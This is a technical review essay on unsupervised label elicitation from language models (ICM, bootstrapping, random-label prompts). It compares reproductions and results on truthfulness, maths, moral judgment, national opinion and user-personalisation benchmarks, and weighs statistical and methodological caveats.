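If a model scores 60% without help and 80% with gold labels, a method that reaches 75% closes three quarters of the gap.

The paper's simplest method puts a few training items into the prompt and labels half of them True and half False at random. This closed between 53% and 93% of the gap to prompts with gold labels. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels. On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 13 and 10 points. Random labels carry no information about truth or helpfulness, so the gain must come from the rest of the prompt, which shows the model what the items look like and what kind of answer to give. The labels themselves also mattered on GSM8K,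 where accuracy reached only about 61% with random labels but about 68% with sixteen correct ones.

Bootstrapping closes most of the remaining gap. Shrivastava and colleagues used two rounds, with eight of the model's own labels in the first prompt and more in the second. Between rounds, the program can enforce consistency. For example, for each mathematics problem, it marks the solution with the highest confidence as True, along with any others with the same answer, and marks the rest False. If the model doesn't lean towards True for any solution, the program marks them all False.

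Bootstrapping with enforced consistency closed 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting and 91% to 99% in fine-tuning. On Alpaca and GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues skipped bootstrapping. They enforced consistency on the model's unaided answers, fine-tuned on the result, and nearly matched gold labels.

They conclude that bootstrapping and logical consistency are the most useful parts of ICM, whereas Wen and colleagues had credited mutual predictability. These views are closer than they sound, because bootstrapping chooses new labels in view of earlier ones, which tends to make the labels more predictable from each other even though the program never computes a mutual predictability score. Still, Fabien Roger, who worked on both projects, wrote under Wen and colleagues' announcement that he had become "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was replicating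 the work, also thought consistency mattered more, along with the words that name the concept, such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness". Those words are human input, though they take almost no effort to provide.

Part of the gap also came from formatting. The original prompts ended with a space, and Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word. After a stray space, they tend to predict a number. Removing the space raised accuracy slightly without examples and more with randomly labelled examples. Wen and colleagues had cited near-chance accuracy without examples as one piece of evidence that the models had not memorised the benchmarks, and this result weakens that argument.

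### Failed reproductions and larger training sets

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On a batch of 256 Alpaca items, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the batch was complete. On the task of guessing an author's gender, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers described similar trouble. But Wen and colleagues also report that a member of their team replicated the findings with separate code and a different model, the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the evidence for ICM itself therefore comes from the original team's runs, while both teams' results support the broader claim that base models can label these benchmarks without human labels.

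A user could keep the Alpaca run's 75% accuracy by stopping it there, but would need some correct labels to know when to stop. About fifty would be enough to distinguish 75% accuracy from 46% almost every time. So human labels can be useful as a check even when the search doesn't need them to find the concept.

ICM is also slow. Each step recomputes the prediction for every item labelled so far, so the total work grows with the square of the number of items. ICM took hours to label 256 items with the 70-billion-parameter model on four H200 processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items from the same dataset in about 40 minutes.

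Gold labels regain a clear advantage when there are many more of them. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled training items as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data. Using one fixed set of labels prevented the collapse but brought no comparable gain. Nobody has tested ICM at this scale.

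Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the larger training runs teach the model something new instead of only bringing out what it already knows. If so, the finding that these concepts need no human labels applies only to getting the model to use what it already knows about them. Training on 30,000 correct labels would still make the model a better judge of mathematics.

### Correct answers inside the consistency rule

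The TruthfulQA result involved human help. Wen and colleagues describe the logical rule for this benchmark as a ban on calling two different answers to the same question True. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, however, Wen's team actually grouped the answers to each question by their gold labels. The model had to give the same label to answers within a group and different labels to answers from different groups.

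The program isn't told which group is true, but the groups rule out most labellings. Six answers to a question can be labelled True or False in 64 ways, and only two of those fit the groups. The model then needs to judge only one answer confidently, and the rule determines the other five labels. With five answers, if a model judged each one correctly 70% of the time and its errors were independent, choosing between the two remaining labellings by majority vote would label all five correctly 84% of the time.

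The groups can also reveal the answer. One TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same gold label. Under the rule, the model must label all four True or all four False. At most one can be correct, so the model can choose False without any knowledge of the cities.

Shrivastava and colleagues say that some of ICM's performance on TruthfulQA might come from this leak, but nobody has measured how much. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule, accuracy fell only moderately, so the leak can't account for most of the result. But in their experiments, ICM's labels beat GPT-4o's by nine percentage points on TruthfulQA and by less than three on GSM8K and Alpaca. The larger lead on TruthfulQA may be partly because GPT-4o labelled each answer separately, without the groups.

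The leak also affects the test of starting labels, because Wen and colleagues ran it on TruthfulQA. Once the model has recognised one answer to a question, the rule can correct wrong labels on all the other answers. Repeating the test on Alpaca or GSM8K would be more convincing, because their logical rules don't use the correct labels.

### Everyday moral judgments

Moral judgments look like a harder case because people disagree about them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applies ICM to them with four base models: the two Llama models that Wen and colleagues used, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B.

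The first dataset was a random sample of 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. One item is the claim that it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. They were more accurate than labels from the assistant versions of the models, even when the assistants' prompts contained many human-labelled examples.

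Fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. However, Alizadeh and colleagues describe the models fine-tuned on human labels as the assistant versions, whereas they trained the base versions on ICM's labels, so the difference could come from the starting model as well as from the labels.

The second dataset was ETHICS, which covers several moral theories. Alizadeh and colleagues used about a thousand items from each of four categories and left out virtue ethics. They report the following accuracies for the base models before and after ICM.

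| Category | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% → 86% | not stated | 67% → 96% |
| Deontology and justice | about 58% → 80% | under 80% → 94% | not stated |
| Utilitarian comparisons | 52% → 60% | 76% → 82% | 49% → 60% |

A commonsense item pairs a description of an action, such as feeding the neighbour's dog expired meat, with the claim that it was clearly wrong. In the deontology items, the model judges whether an excuse or a duty is reasonable, and in the justice items, whether a claim to fair treatment is reasonable. In the utilitarian items, it judges which of two experiences is more pleasant.

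Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people, but the items hardly require that. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, who created ETHICS in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), asked annotators to rank experiences by how pleasant they would be for the person in the scenario. People can reasonably differ about which outcome is better in an example that Alizadeh and colleagues give, where a younger brother either giggles during hide and seek or gets tired enough to take a nap without whining.

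Disagreement among people may therefore explain the results better. For commonsense morality, deontology and justice, Hendrycks and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of five annotators agreed, but for the utilitarian rankings they required only four of seven. *JETHICS* (2025), which describes a Japanese counterpart of the dataset, reports agreement for each category on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Commonsense morality scored 0.74, the deontology and justice tasks between 0.61 and 0.78, and utilitarian comparisons only 0.18. ICM did best where people agreed and worst where they didn't. The Japanese annotators judged different items, so this parallel doesn't directly explain ICM's results.

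Low agreement can't fully explain the smaller models' scores. The best of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on nearly 14,000 labelled comparisons reached 82% on the standard test. Llama 70B matched this without labels, though on a different sample. Llama 8B and Mistral scored only 60%. Either they lacked the relevant knowledge or ICM failed to bring it out, and comparing them with a model trained on so many labels can't show which.

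The study also doesn't establish how much of its success is due to ICM. Alizadeh and colleagues didn't test random labels or bootstrapping on the base models, although these simpler methods recovered most of the gap on other benchmarks. They don't say how they applied the logical rule to single statements, which matters because the ETHICS data mark which scenarios belong together. For the short commonsense items, each annotator wrote one scenario in which someone does something clearly wrong and another in which they don't. A rule that gave such pairs opposite labels would pass on human information, much as the TruthfulQA groups do. The models may also have memorised ETHICS, which has been public since 2020.

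In a further experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM's labels for 4,000 Norm Bank items to train a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers during training. This reward model labelled the rest of the roughly 199,000 items, and a final one trained on all of them judged 71% to 75% of test items correctly, close to the accuracy of a counterpart trained on human labels. An assistant trained with scores from the unsupervised reward model won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with scores from the human-supervised model, but they don't say who or what judged the comparisons. Alizadeh and colleagues left the experiment out of the version they published in conference proceedings.

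### Human rights for 213 groups

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias by combining 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as "poor people" or "immigrants", to make 8,094 statements. A model errs if it fails to affirm a right for one of the groups. On average, the base models made errors on 11.97% of statements, the assistant versions on 9.85%, and ICM on 4.1%. ICM helped most with groups defined by appearance, continent, race or economic status, and least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

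Coherence has an advantage on this test that it wouldn't have on most moral questions, because the correct label for a given right is the same for all 213 groups. A search that makes labels predictable from each other therefore tends to remove the differences that count as bias. A program that labelled everything True would be wrong on about 18% of the present-tense statements, because seven of the 38 describe abuses such as slavery or torture. ICM had a lower error rate, so it did more than label everything True. But the test can't show whether ICM would treat groups well when fairness requires treating them differently.

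The present-tense wording also mixes morality with fact. A model that rejects "people from North Korea have the right to leave any country" may be describing how North Korea treats its citizens. When Alizadeh and colleagues changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, all models made fewer errors. They see this as evidence that models have learned human aspirations against bias. It also shows that changing a single word can make it much clearer to a model which concept its user means.

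### Judgments on which people already agree

The results on ETHICS support a narrower claim than the word "morality" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded ambiguous dilemmas. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed items on which annotators disagreed too much. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, and dropped highly political or sexual ones. The annotators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. When ten people in India relabelled each short commonsense test item, their majority agreed with the original label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that many of the differences came from idioms and misunderstandings.

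After this filtering, "wrong" behaves much like a factual concept. Almost everyone would give the same label, and a model trained on a lot of human writing has probably seen that consensus expressed many times. Canavan and colleagues warn that benchmarks on which every item has a definite answer can make unsupervised methods look better than they would be in practice. ETHICS is such a benchmark by design.

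Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 contested stories, on which 40% to 60% of voters took each side, and left them unlabelled. Any single label would match at most 60% of the votes on one of these stories, compared with at least 95% for a story in the main dataset. The three models they trained could barely distinguish contested stories from clear ones by how uncertain their predictions were, scoring 56%, 58% and 69% on a scale where 50% is chance.

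ICM would also return labels for the contested stories, and they might be highly coherent. The commenter replicating ICM ran it on everyday moral dilemmas and thought it had found a way to explain a major source of variation among them. That could be a real moral division, but coherence gives no reason to prefer one side of it. Someone has to decide whose judgments such labels should match before they can be scored.

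## National and political groups, anchored by a name and then by four human labels

Naming a group specifies whose judgments the labels should match. People disagree about whether the government should do more to reduce inequality, but a survey can establish how most Nigerians or most Republicans answer. Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to predict such majority answers for thirteen countries and three American political groups. At first they used only a persona, such as the country's name, as the anchor. They then added a handful of human labels for three countries with poor results.

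### From a group's name to examples in a prompt

The program starts with a persona that the user's query explicitly states and a pool of questions on which the group may have a view. It turns the possible answers into claims, for example that the majority of people from Brazil would say women "should" have equal rights with men. For each group, the base version of Llama 70B then searches from a random start for the most coherent set of True and False labels. The group's name, which appears in every claim, influences every prediction, as do the labels already in the prompt. If those labels describe Brazilians as liberal on several questions, they can make the model more likely to predict a liberal answer to the next one. A single search takes four to six hours.

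The labelled claims then serve as examples in a prompt for the assistant version of the same model, which predicts the group's answers to new questions. Mahbub and colleagues label with the base model because earlier research suggests that base models reflect differences between countries better than assistants do. For the three datasets that don't involve free writing, they split the questions into four parts and test the assistant on each part with examples from the other three.

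*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. Mahbub and colleagues kept 180 questions that had answers from all thirteen countries. They dropped questions with five-point scales, so the test covers which answer a country favoured but not how strongly people felt. OpinionQA consists of Pew questions put to Americans, and the personas are Democrats, Republicans and independents.

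The other two datasets use different tasks. In Persona-Tailoring, the model predicts which of two replies suits a conversation style, such as "direct, concise, fact-first". In OvertonBench, the assistant answers a political question on behalf of a political group. It is given examples of answers that ICM labelled as representative of that group. Another language model then scores how well the new answer represents the group, on a scale up to 5.

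### Results with the name as the only anchor

The gold label marks the most common answer among the group's respondents. On all four datasets, examples with ICM's labels worked about as well as examples with gold labels.

| Dataset | No examples | ICM labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 63.9% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | 66% to 85%, depending on the style | 78.7% | 79.2% |
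| OvertonBench (average score) | 3.79 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

The name alone therefore gave the model enough information to produce useful examples. The content of the labels also mattered, because the assistant's accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA fell to 61.4% when the examples had random labels, lower than with no examples. Random labels had helped base models on other benchmarks by showing them the format of the task, but an assistant model apparently doesn't need to be shown the format.

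ICM's labels matched gold labels when used as examples, but they were right about 81% of the time on average across the thirteen countries, ranging from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. Even perfect examples raised the assistant's accuracy by only about seven points, which left little room for better labels to show an advantage. A user who already has the questions may do better to use ICM's labels directly. They were about nine points more accurate than the assistant's answers to new questions, perhaps partly because the search can compare rival answers to the same question.

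### Does coherence make the examples work?

Mahbub and colleagues argue that ICM's labels make good examples because they are coherent. To test this, they randomly changed some of each group's labels until the set was less coherent but its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original. With two possible labels, keeping accuracy nearly constant means correcting some mistakes and introducing about as many new ones. They averaged the results over five such sets.

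They report that ICM's labels beat this control by about eight points on both survey datasets, and that on GlobalOpinionQA the control did no better than a prompt without examples. Their results for individual folds show a smaller effect.

| GlobalOpinionQA | No examples | Control | ICM labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 60.3% | 64.6% | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| Fold 2 | 64.8% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 70.4% |
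| Fold 3 | 64.0% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 68.0% |
| Fold 4 | 66.5% | 72.9% | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 67.0% | 71.7% | 70.9% |

On these figures, ICM beats the control by 4.7 points, and the control beats the prompt without examples by three. The eight-point figure matches ICM's lead over the prompt without examples. ICM clearly led the control in three of the four folds and had no lead in the other. A paired t-test on the four differences gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the folds alone don't rule out chance.

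A repetition with six models, two each from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, provides better support. The control did worse than ICM in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The combinations share questions, so they are not independent tests, but chance is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern. The pattern also fits Qiu and colleagues' theory that coherence acts as a regularizer.

Still, the control changes more than coherence. Suppose 90% of Brazilians say women should have equal rights, and another question splits them 52 to 48. A model that knows something about Brazil will rarely mislabel the claim about women's rights but could easily get the close question wrong. Random changes affect both kinds of question, so the control may include an example in which most Brazilians oppose equal rights for women. That example is far more misleading than a mistake on the close question,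 even though accuracy counts each as one error.

The assistant is also derived from the base model that produced the labels. ICM's mistakes tend to match that model's predictions, so they may do little to change the assistant's other predictions, whereas the control's mistakes contradict the base model's predictions. Putting one family's labels into another family's prompts would help separate this effect from coherence, as would a control whose mistakes fall on equally close questions.

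Coherence is also not enough by itself. A typical set of Republican answers would be highly coherent in a prompt about Democrats, but it would mislead the assistant. The experiment supports only the conclusion that, among label sets of equal accuracy, those whose mistakes fit the model's expectations make better examples.

When Mahbub and colleagues asked the assistant about two opposing answers separately, it labelled exactly one of them True more often with ICM's coherent examples than with gold ones. On GlobalOpinionQA, ICM's labels also did better than gold labels when the prompt contained only 20 or 30 examples.

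### Groups for which the name was not enough

The averages hide large differences between groups. With ICM's examples, accuracy rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and fell for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that sparse or unrepresentative training text is the cause.

The accuracy of the labels doesn't explain these differences. ICM labelled 79% of the claims correctly for both Jordan and Russia, yet only Jordan gained. Pakistan had the least accurate labels but isn't among the countries that Mahbub and colleagues single out as failures. Britain later appears among the three weakest countries. Sparse data may be the problem for Nigeria, but it doesn't explain Britain's result, because English-language training text must contain a great deal of British opinion.

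Mahbub and colleagues also observe that, on GlobalOpinionQA, the countries that started with low accuracy gained the most. This seems to conflict with their view that the least represented populations benefit least. Both could be true if low accuracy has two causes. The model may have learned a country's opinions but fail to use them without examples, in which case coherent labels help, or it may not have learned them, in which case coherent labels don't help. Low accuracy without examples is therefore not enough to determine whether a group needs human labels.

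Among the political groups in OpinionQA, Democrats and Republicans gained significantly and independents did not. ICM's labels were about 90% accurate for the two parties but only 76% for independents. Independents include people who lean towards either party, so different people may make up the majority on each question. A party's answers to nine questions help a lot in predicting its answer to a tenth, but this connection is weaker for independents, so checking labels for coherence is less informative. Sparse training data are unlikely to explain the weaker result for independents, because American politics gets so much coverage.

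On OvertonBench, by contrast, ICM's examples raised the score for independents from 3.82 to 4.18. They also raised the score for Republicans from 2.80 to 3.88, while the score for Democrats started at 4.75 and had little room to rise. A written answer can represent independents by acknowledging several views, which a True or False label for the majority's answer cannot do.

Results also varied with the labelling model. On GlobalOpinionQA, only Llama 70B fully matched the gain from gold labels, and most of the others recovered between half and two thirds of it. On three of the four datasets, the smallest model, OLMo-3 7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with none. The smaller model in each family gained more than the larger one on Persona-Tailoring, where a model needs no knowledge of a foreign country to choose, for example, a concise reply for someone who wants one.

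### Fixing the answers to the least certain questions

For the weakest countries, Mahbub and colleagues took the question with the least predictable label, set its label to the true answer and held it fixed, then reran the search. They did this once in each fold, so each search had only one fixed human label, and the four labels per country are a total across folds.

They compared this with choosing the question at random and with what they call active learning, which picks the question on which the model is least confident when it predicts from examples in a prompt. Each pair of figures in the table below gives the assistant's accuracy on test questions, then the accuracy of ICM's labels.

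| Country | Labels from the main experiment, without human input | Least predictable label | Active learning | Random question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 84% | 76% / 90% | 72% / 83% | 61% / 77% |
| Indonesia | 82% | 61% / 75% | 54% / 72% | 54% / 81% |
| Nigeria | 77% | 70% / 92% | 37% / 61% | 42% / 79% |

Choosing the least predictable label gave the best test accuracy in all three countries. Mahbub and colleagues say it also gave the most accurate labels, but for Indonesia, choosing a question at random gave more accurate ones. They report that the gains over the search without human labels were modest for Indonesia, substantial for Britain and largest for Nigeria.

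The size of the Nigerian gain is unclear. Mahbub and colleagues report a gain of 33% and describe it as a jump of more than thirty points from a roughly even baseline. A jump that large would bring Nigeria to about 80% or more, but the comparison gives 70%. A relative gain of 33%, from about 53% to 70%, would fit the baseline and the final accuracy, but it is only 17 points.

Coherence fell in all three countries, as expected. Of the three ways of choosing a question, asking about the least predictable label left the highest final coherence. This may have little to do with finding a better account of the country's opinions. If the model gives both labels for a claim a probability near one half, setting the label to either one barely lowers coherence. A random question may show that a confident label was wrong, and changing that label to the human's answer lowers the score much more.

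### How far to trust the gains

One correct answer seems to have had an implausibly large effect on the labels. Nigeria's labels were 77% accurate without human input. When the search received a single correct answer, accuracy was 92% with one kind of question and 61% with another. ICM labelled roughly 100 claims per country (Japan's accuracy of 80.81%, for instance, is 80 out of 99, and the other twelve accuracies fit similar totals), so these changes amount to a rise of about 15 correct labels and a fall of about 16.

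A fixed label can set off a chain of changes, but any small disturbance can also make an annealing search end in a different place. Mahbub and colleagues used the same random seed for all of these searches, so we can't tell how much the results would vary without any human label. Running the unaided search for Nigeria with twenty different seeds would measure that variation. If its label accuracy ranged from 60% to 90%, the human answer might have contributed very little.

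The test sets are also small. With about 100 test claims, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of nearly five points, or more if several claims come from the same question. Chance could produce Indonesia's seven-point advantage over the other two methods and Britain's four-point advantage over active learning, but not Nigeria's 28-point advantage over a random question, unless results vary very widely between searches.

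Mahbub and colleagues give two descriptions of how they selected the three countries. In the main text, they say they focused on the countries with the lowest accuracy under ICM. Countries picked for a poor result tend to improve on a second attempt because part of the poor result was bad luck. The comparison with random questions partly allows for this, since those searches had the same chance to improve. In an appendix, however, they say they reported the countries with statistically significant differences. Choosing results that way exaggerates the reported differences.

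The same amount of human input produced no significant change for any of the other ten countries. If human labels had no effect for any country, thirteen tests at the 5% level would produce three or more significant results only about 2.5% of the time. This favours a real effect for at least one country, provided that the tests allow for the variation between searches.

*Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (Pei, 2026), a master's thesis by one of Mahbub's co-authors, describes another way to add human input, called human-guided correction, which makes limited revisions to the labels after the search. The thesis suggests that this may work but evaluates it on a separate, local part of OpinionQA. Any improvement there can't be added to the main result, in which ICM's examples reached 81.93% and gold examples 81.03%.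 Those two figures match the joint paper's after rounding, so they don't independently confirm its result.

### Choosing questions that reveal more

A question can be uncertain without being informative. If a country is evenly divided on some isolated issue, the model may have good reason to be unsure, and learning which side is slightly larger reveals nothing about other issues. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, separate uncertainty that more answers could remove from variation that would remain however many questions one asked. They choose the question x with the highest expected information gain,

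H(Z | answers so far) − E[H(Z | answers so far, and the answer to x)].

Z stands for the answers one wants to predict, and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model simulates possible answers to x and calculates how much each would reduce its uncertainty about Z. The expectation E averages these reductions over the simulated answers.

Suppose the model is evenly split on whether most Nigerians prefer tea to coffee, and 80% sure that they would give the traditional answer to a question about family life. If ten other questions about family life follow the same pattern, asking the first one settles all ten and removes about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about them. Asking about tea removes none of that uncertainty, but a rule of always asking the least certain question would choose tea.

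Wang and colleagues tested their method on survey respondents from OpinionQA, students answering mathematics questions and a game of twenty questions. In each of 10,000 trials, the program chose from 20 candidate questions about a person or object and then predicted the answers to five others. Choosing by information gain beat random choice, and it helped most with answers that fewer than 30% of the population gave, which makes it promising for groups with unusual opinions. However, they first trained the model on many earlier respondents. Someone studying countries has far fewer earlier cases to train on, and nobody appears to have combined this method with ICM.

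Neither method is good at finding the model's confident mistakes. If the model attributes a stereotyped opinion to Nigerians and all the related labels agree with the stereotype, each label looks highly predictable, so Mahbub and colleagues' procedure would never ask about any of them. Information gain has a similar weakness because it relies on answers simulated by the same model, and a confident model simulates almost no surprising answers.

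Wang and colleagues prove a bound that shows how costly such mistakes can be. The expected log-probability that the model gives to the true answers is at least

E_p[log p(Z)] − √(E_p[log² p(Z)] · χ²(q‖p)),

where p is the model's distribution after the questions it has chosen, q is the true distribution, and E_p is an average over p. The quantity χ² adds up (q − p)²/p over the possible answers, so it becomes very large when the model gives a low probability to a common answer. Consider a question with two answers that are in fact equally likely. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the square root is about 0.3. If it gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the square root is about 2.3, and the guarantee is much weaker.

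Confidence scores in these experiments were also imprecise. Mahbub and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On GlobalOpinionQA, the gap was 19 percentage points without examples and still 15 with ICM's examples. These figures describe the assistant's predictions, not the scores that rank questions during the search, but they are a reason not to treat high confidence as proof of knowledge.

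A few random questions would help check whether the model's confidence is justified. If it is, ten randomly chosen items to which the model assigns 95% confidence would include three or more mistakes only about 1% of the time. Finding three would therefore be a strong sign that the model is wrong about the group in ways that its least certain questions don't reveal. The random questions in Mahbub and colleagues' comparison didn't provide this check, because each search used only one and treated it as a constraint.

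### What a label about a country costs

The program took each "human label" from existing survey results, without questioning any Nigerians for the experiment, so each label summarises the answers of many people. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports more than 1,000 completed questionnaires per country in the World Values Survey, one of the two sources. Four labels take little effort to obtain when a survey organisation has already asked the question, but for a new question each label could require a poll.

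Asking one person instead would often give the wrong label. If 60% of a country holds the majority view, a randomly chosen citizen gives the other answer 40% of the time. If four citizens each answered one such question, all four labels would be correct only 13% of the time. A vote among eleven people would find the majority view in about 75% of cases, and a vote among 101 people in about 98%. Close questions need larger samples, and the least certain questions may often be close ones. Because the search keeps these labels fixed, it can't correct a wrong one.

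An expert on Nigerian politics might be cheaper than a poll, but the expert's labels would be beliefs about Nigerian opinion and would carry much the same risk of stereotypes as the model's. Nobody has tested the procedure with experts or small groups of citizens, so the evidence for four labels applies only to labels taken from accurate survey results.

Pew publishes its survey findings, and the model's training text may also include articles about them. For some countries, ICM's labels could then reflect memorized poll results instead of opinions inferred from what people there have written. Questions from surveys published after the model was trained would be a fairer test, and closer to the situation in which someone would need the method.

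### A majority's answer is not a member's view

If a country splits 60 to 40 on a question, even a correct prediction of the majority's answer is wrong for two citizens in five. If every question had two possible answers and the same split, a model that identified the majority's answer 71.7% of the time, as the assistant did with ICM's labels, would match a randomly chosen citizen only about 54% of the time. Treating individual Brazilians according to the label for Brazil would then be only slightly more accurate than guessing at random.

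A smaller problem is that the claims describe what "the majority" would answer, but the gold label is based on the most common answer. On a question with three options, the most common answer might have only 45% support, so the claim would be false as written but labelled true.

A group's opinions also need not be coherent in the way one person's are. Suppose a third of a country wants both higher pensions and lower taxes, a third wants only higher pensions, and a third wants only lower taxes. Two thirds support higher pensions, two thirds support lower taxes, and two thirds reject the combination. These three majority answers contradict one another even though each citizen's views are consistent. A search that favours mutually predictable labels may therefore produce a more coherent set of opinions than the group has, and fixing one true answer could cause the search to change another true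 answer to fit.

Mahbub and colleagues define their aim as steering a model towards a group's values, which is compatible with using majority answers. A system meant to represent the whole group would instead have to predict the share of people on each side. Adding more majority labels would not provide those shares, because a 51% majority and a 95% majority get the same label.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, keep the members separate. Their method chooses which question to ask in each round and which people should answer it. It picks the question with the highest expected information gain, summed over all members. A graph neural network, which connects people to their demographic features and past answers, then groups similar people. The program asks one representative of each group, estimates everyone else's answers, and adds those estimates to the record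 it uses to choose the next question.

Ding and colleagues trained this system on survey respondents in the American South and tested it on respondents in the West. In the CES, a national election survey, the system could question 10% of the group in each round. Its accuracy was 17% higher in relative terms than the best competing method's after one round, and about 13% higher after four. Much of the gain came from using people's similarities to fill in missing answers. When a language model filled them in without using the connections between people, the results did not consistently improve.

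Absolute accuracy remained low. In one set of trials, after four rounds, the system correctly predicted 48.8% of members' answers to new questions when it asked 10% of the group in each round, and 50.7% when it asked half. Asking five times as many people added only about two points to the average. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 71.7% for countries, because the questions and numbers of options differ.

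The extra answers made a much larger difference for people who were hard to predict. Ding and colleagues ranked respondents by how much the predictions improved once the system saw their real answers. For the top 10%, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 54.5% when the share of people questioned increased from a tenth to a half. Part of that rise comes from selecting respondents by their improvement, but it still means that similar people's answers were a poor substitute for asking these respondents directly.

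## What a profile and a few past choices reveal about one user

Some people are hard to predict from the answers of others like them, so a model that labels data on their behalf needs information about them as individuals. That information could be a profile, such as an occupation or a set of personality traits, or a record of past choices. Four studies from 2026 measure how well models predict from one or the other, two with real people and two with fictional users. None of them searches for consistent labels, so they show how informative an anchor is but not how well ICM would use it.

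### What a profile adds

For *VIBE-BENCH*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) created 3,504 fictional users, each with two to four past chatbot conversations. The conversations contain clues to the user's job, interests and personality, as described by the standard Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In one task, the user describes a distressing event, and the model must suggest a way of coping that suits the user's personality. In the other, the model judges whether the user's leisure interests match those typical of their occupation.

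Across six models, replies used the right coping strategy an average of 21.5% of the time with no personal information and 24.2% with a summary of the user's past conversations, a gain of three or four of the 128 test cases. Giving the models the full conversations lowered accuracy to 18.4%. On the second task, where guessing gives 50%, the summary raised accuracy to 62.2% and the full conversations raised it to 60.8%.

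The models were better at identifying a personality than at drawing conclusions from it. After training, two models recovered the main trait from the conversations more than 96% of the time. But when Jiang and colleagues stated the trait, so that the models only had to find the matching strategy, fine-tuned models were right in 57% and 68% of cases. They were always right when the text stated the user's preferred strategy.

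The correct answers in this benchmark follow a rule that links each trait to certain coping strategies, so fictional users with the same trait choose from the same list. Real people may not, so a model could learn the rule perfectly and still be wrong about a particular person. Jiang and colleagues treat such links as weak evidence about individuals that shouldn't override what users say they want.

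*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared personality labels with stated preferences. Each of its 1,200 fictional preferences expresses a high or low level of one Big Five trait and comes with a four-option question. For example, a user who only enjoys concerts from the standing area near the stage asks about festival tickets, and the right answer is a pass for the front of the crowd. The models saw other preferences, trait labels or nothing about the user, but never the preference that directly settles the question.

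| Model | No information | Five preferences, mixed traits | Five preferences, relevant trait | The same five with trait labels | Trait labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 25.8% | 29.3% | 63.0% | 76.0% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 33.8% | 29.5% | 88.8% | 89.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 63.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 61.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 97.8% |

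For the two stronger models, trait labels look almost as informative as five relevant preferences, but in that condition the answer options were labelled with traits too. Zhao and colleagues designed the questions so that only the right option has the same trait as the user's preference. A model could find the answer by matching labels, without knowing how personality affects choices. Gemma and Llama often failed even at this matching. Gemma did well on most of the high traits and very badly on the low ones, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a bias towards positive-sounding options.

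Some evidence from people suggests that the traits matter. Fifteen annotators took a personality test, then saw questions matched to their own strongest traits, and preferred the intended answer 91% of the time. The group was small, though, and the options were designed to differ on exactly the trait in question.

### How many past choices help

The high scores in the relevant-trait column depend on knowing which trait the question is about, but a real user's history is mixed and unlabelled. Zhao and colleagues trained a retrieval program to pick out preferences that share the question's trait. Gemma's accuracy was 43% with this program's selections and 30% with those of a standard program that looks for similar topics.

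Giving Gemini a longer mixed history didn't help either. Its accuracy was 61.5% with five mixed preferences and 59.5% with 25. Each figure covers 400 questions, so chance could easily produce a two-point drop, and the result doesn't establish that a longer history does harm.

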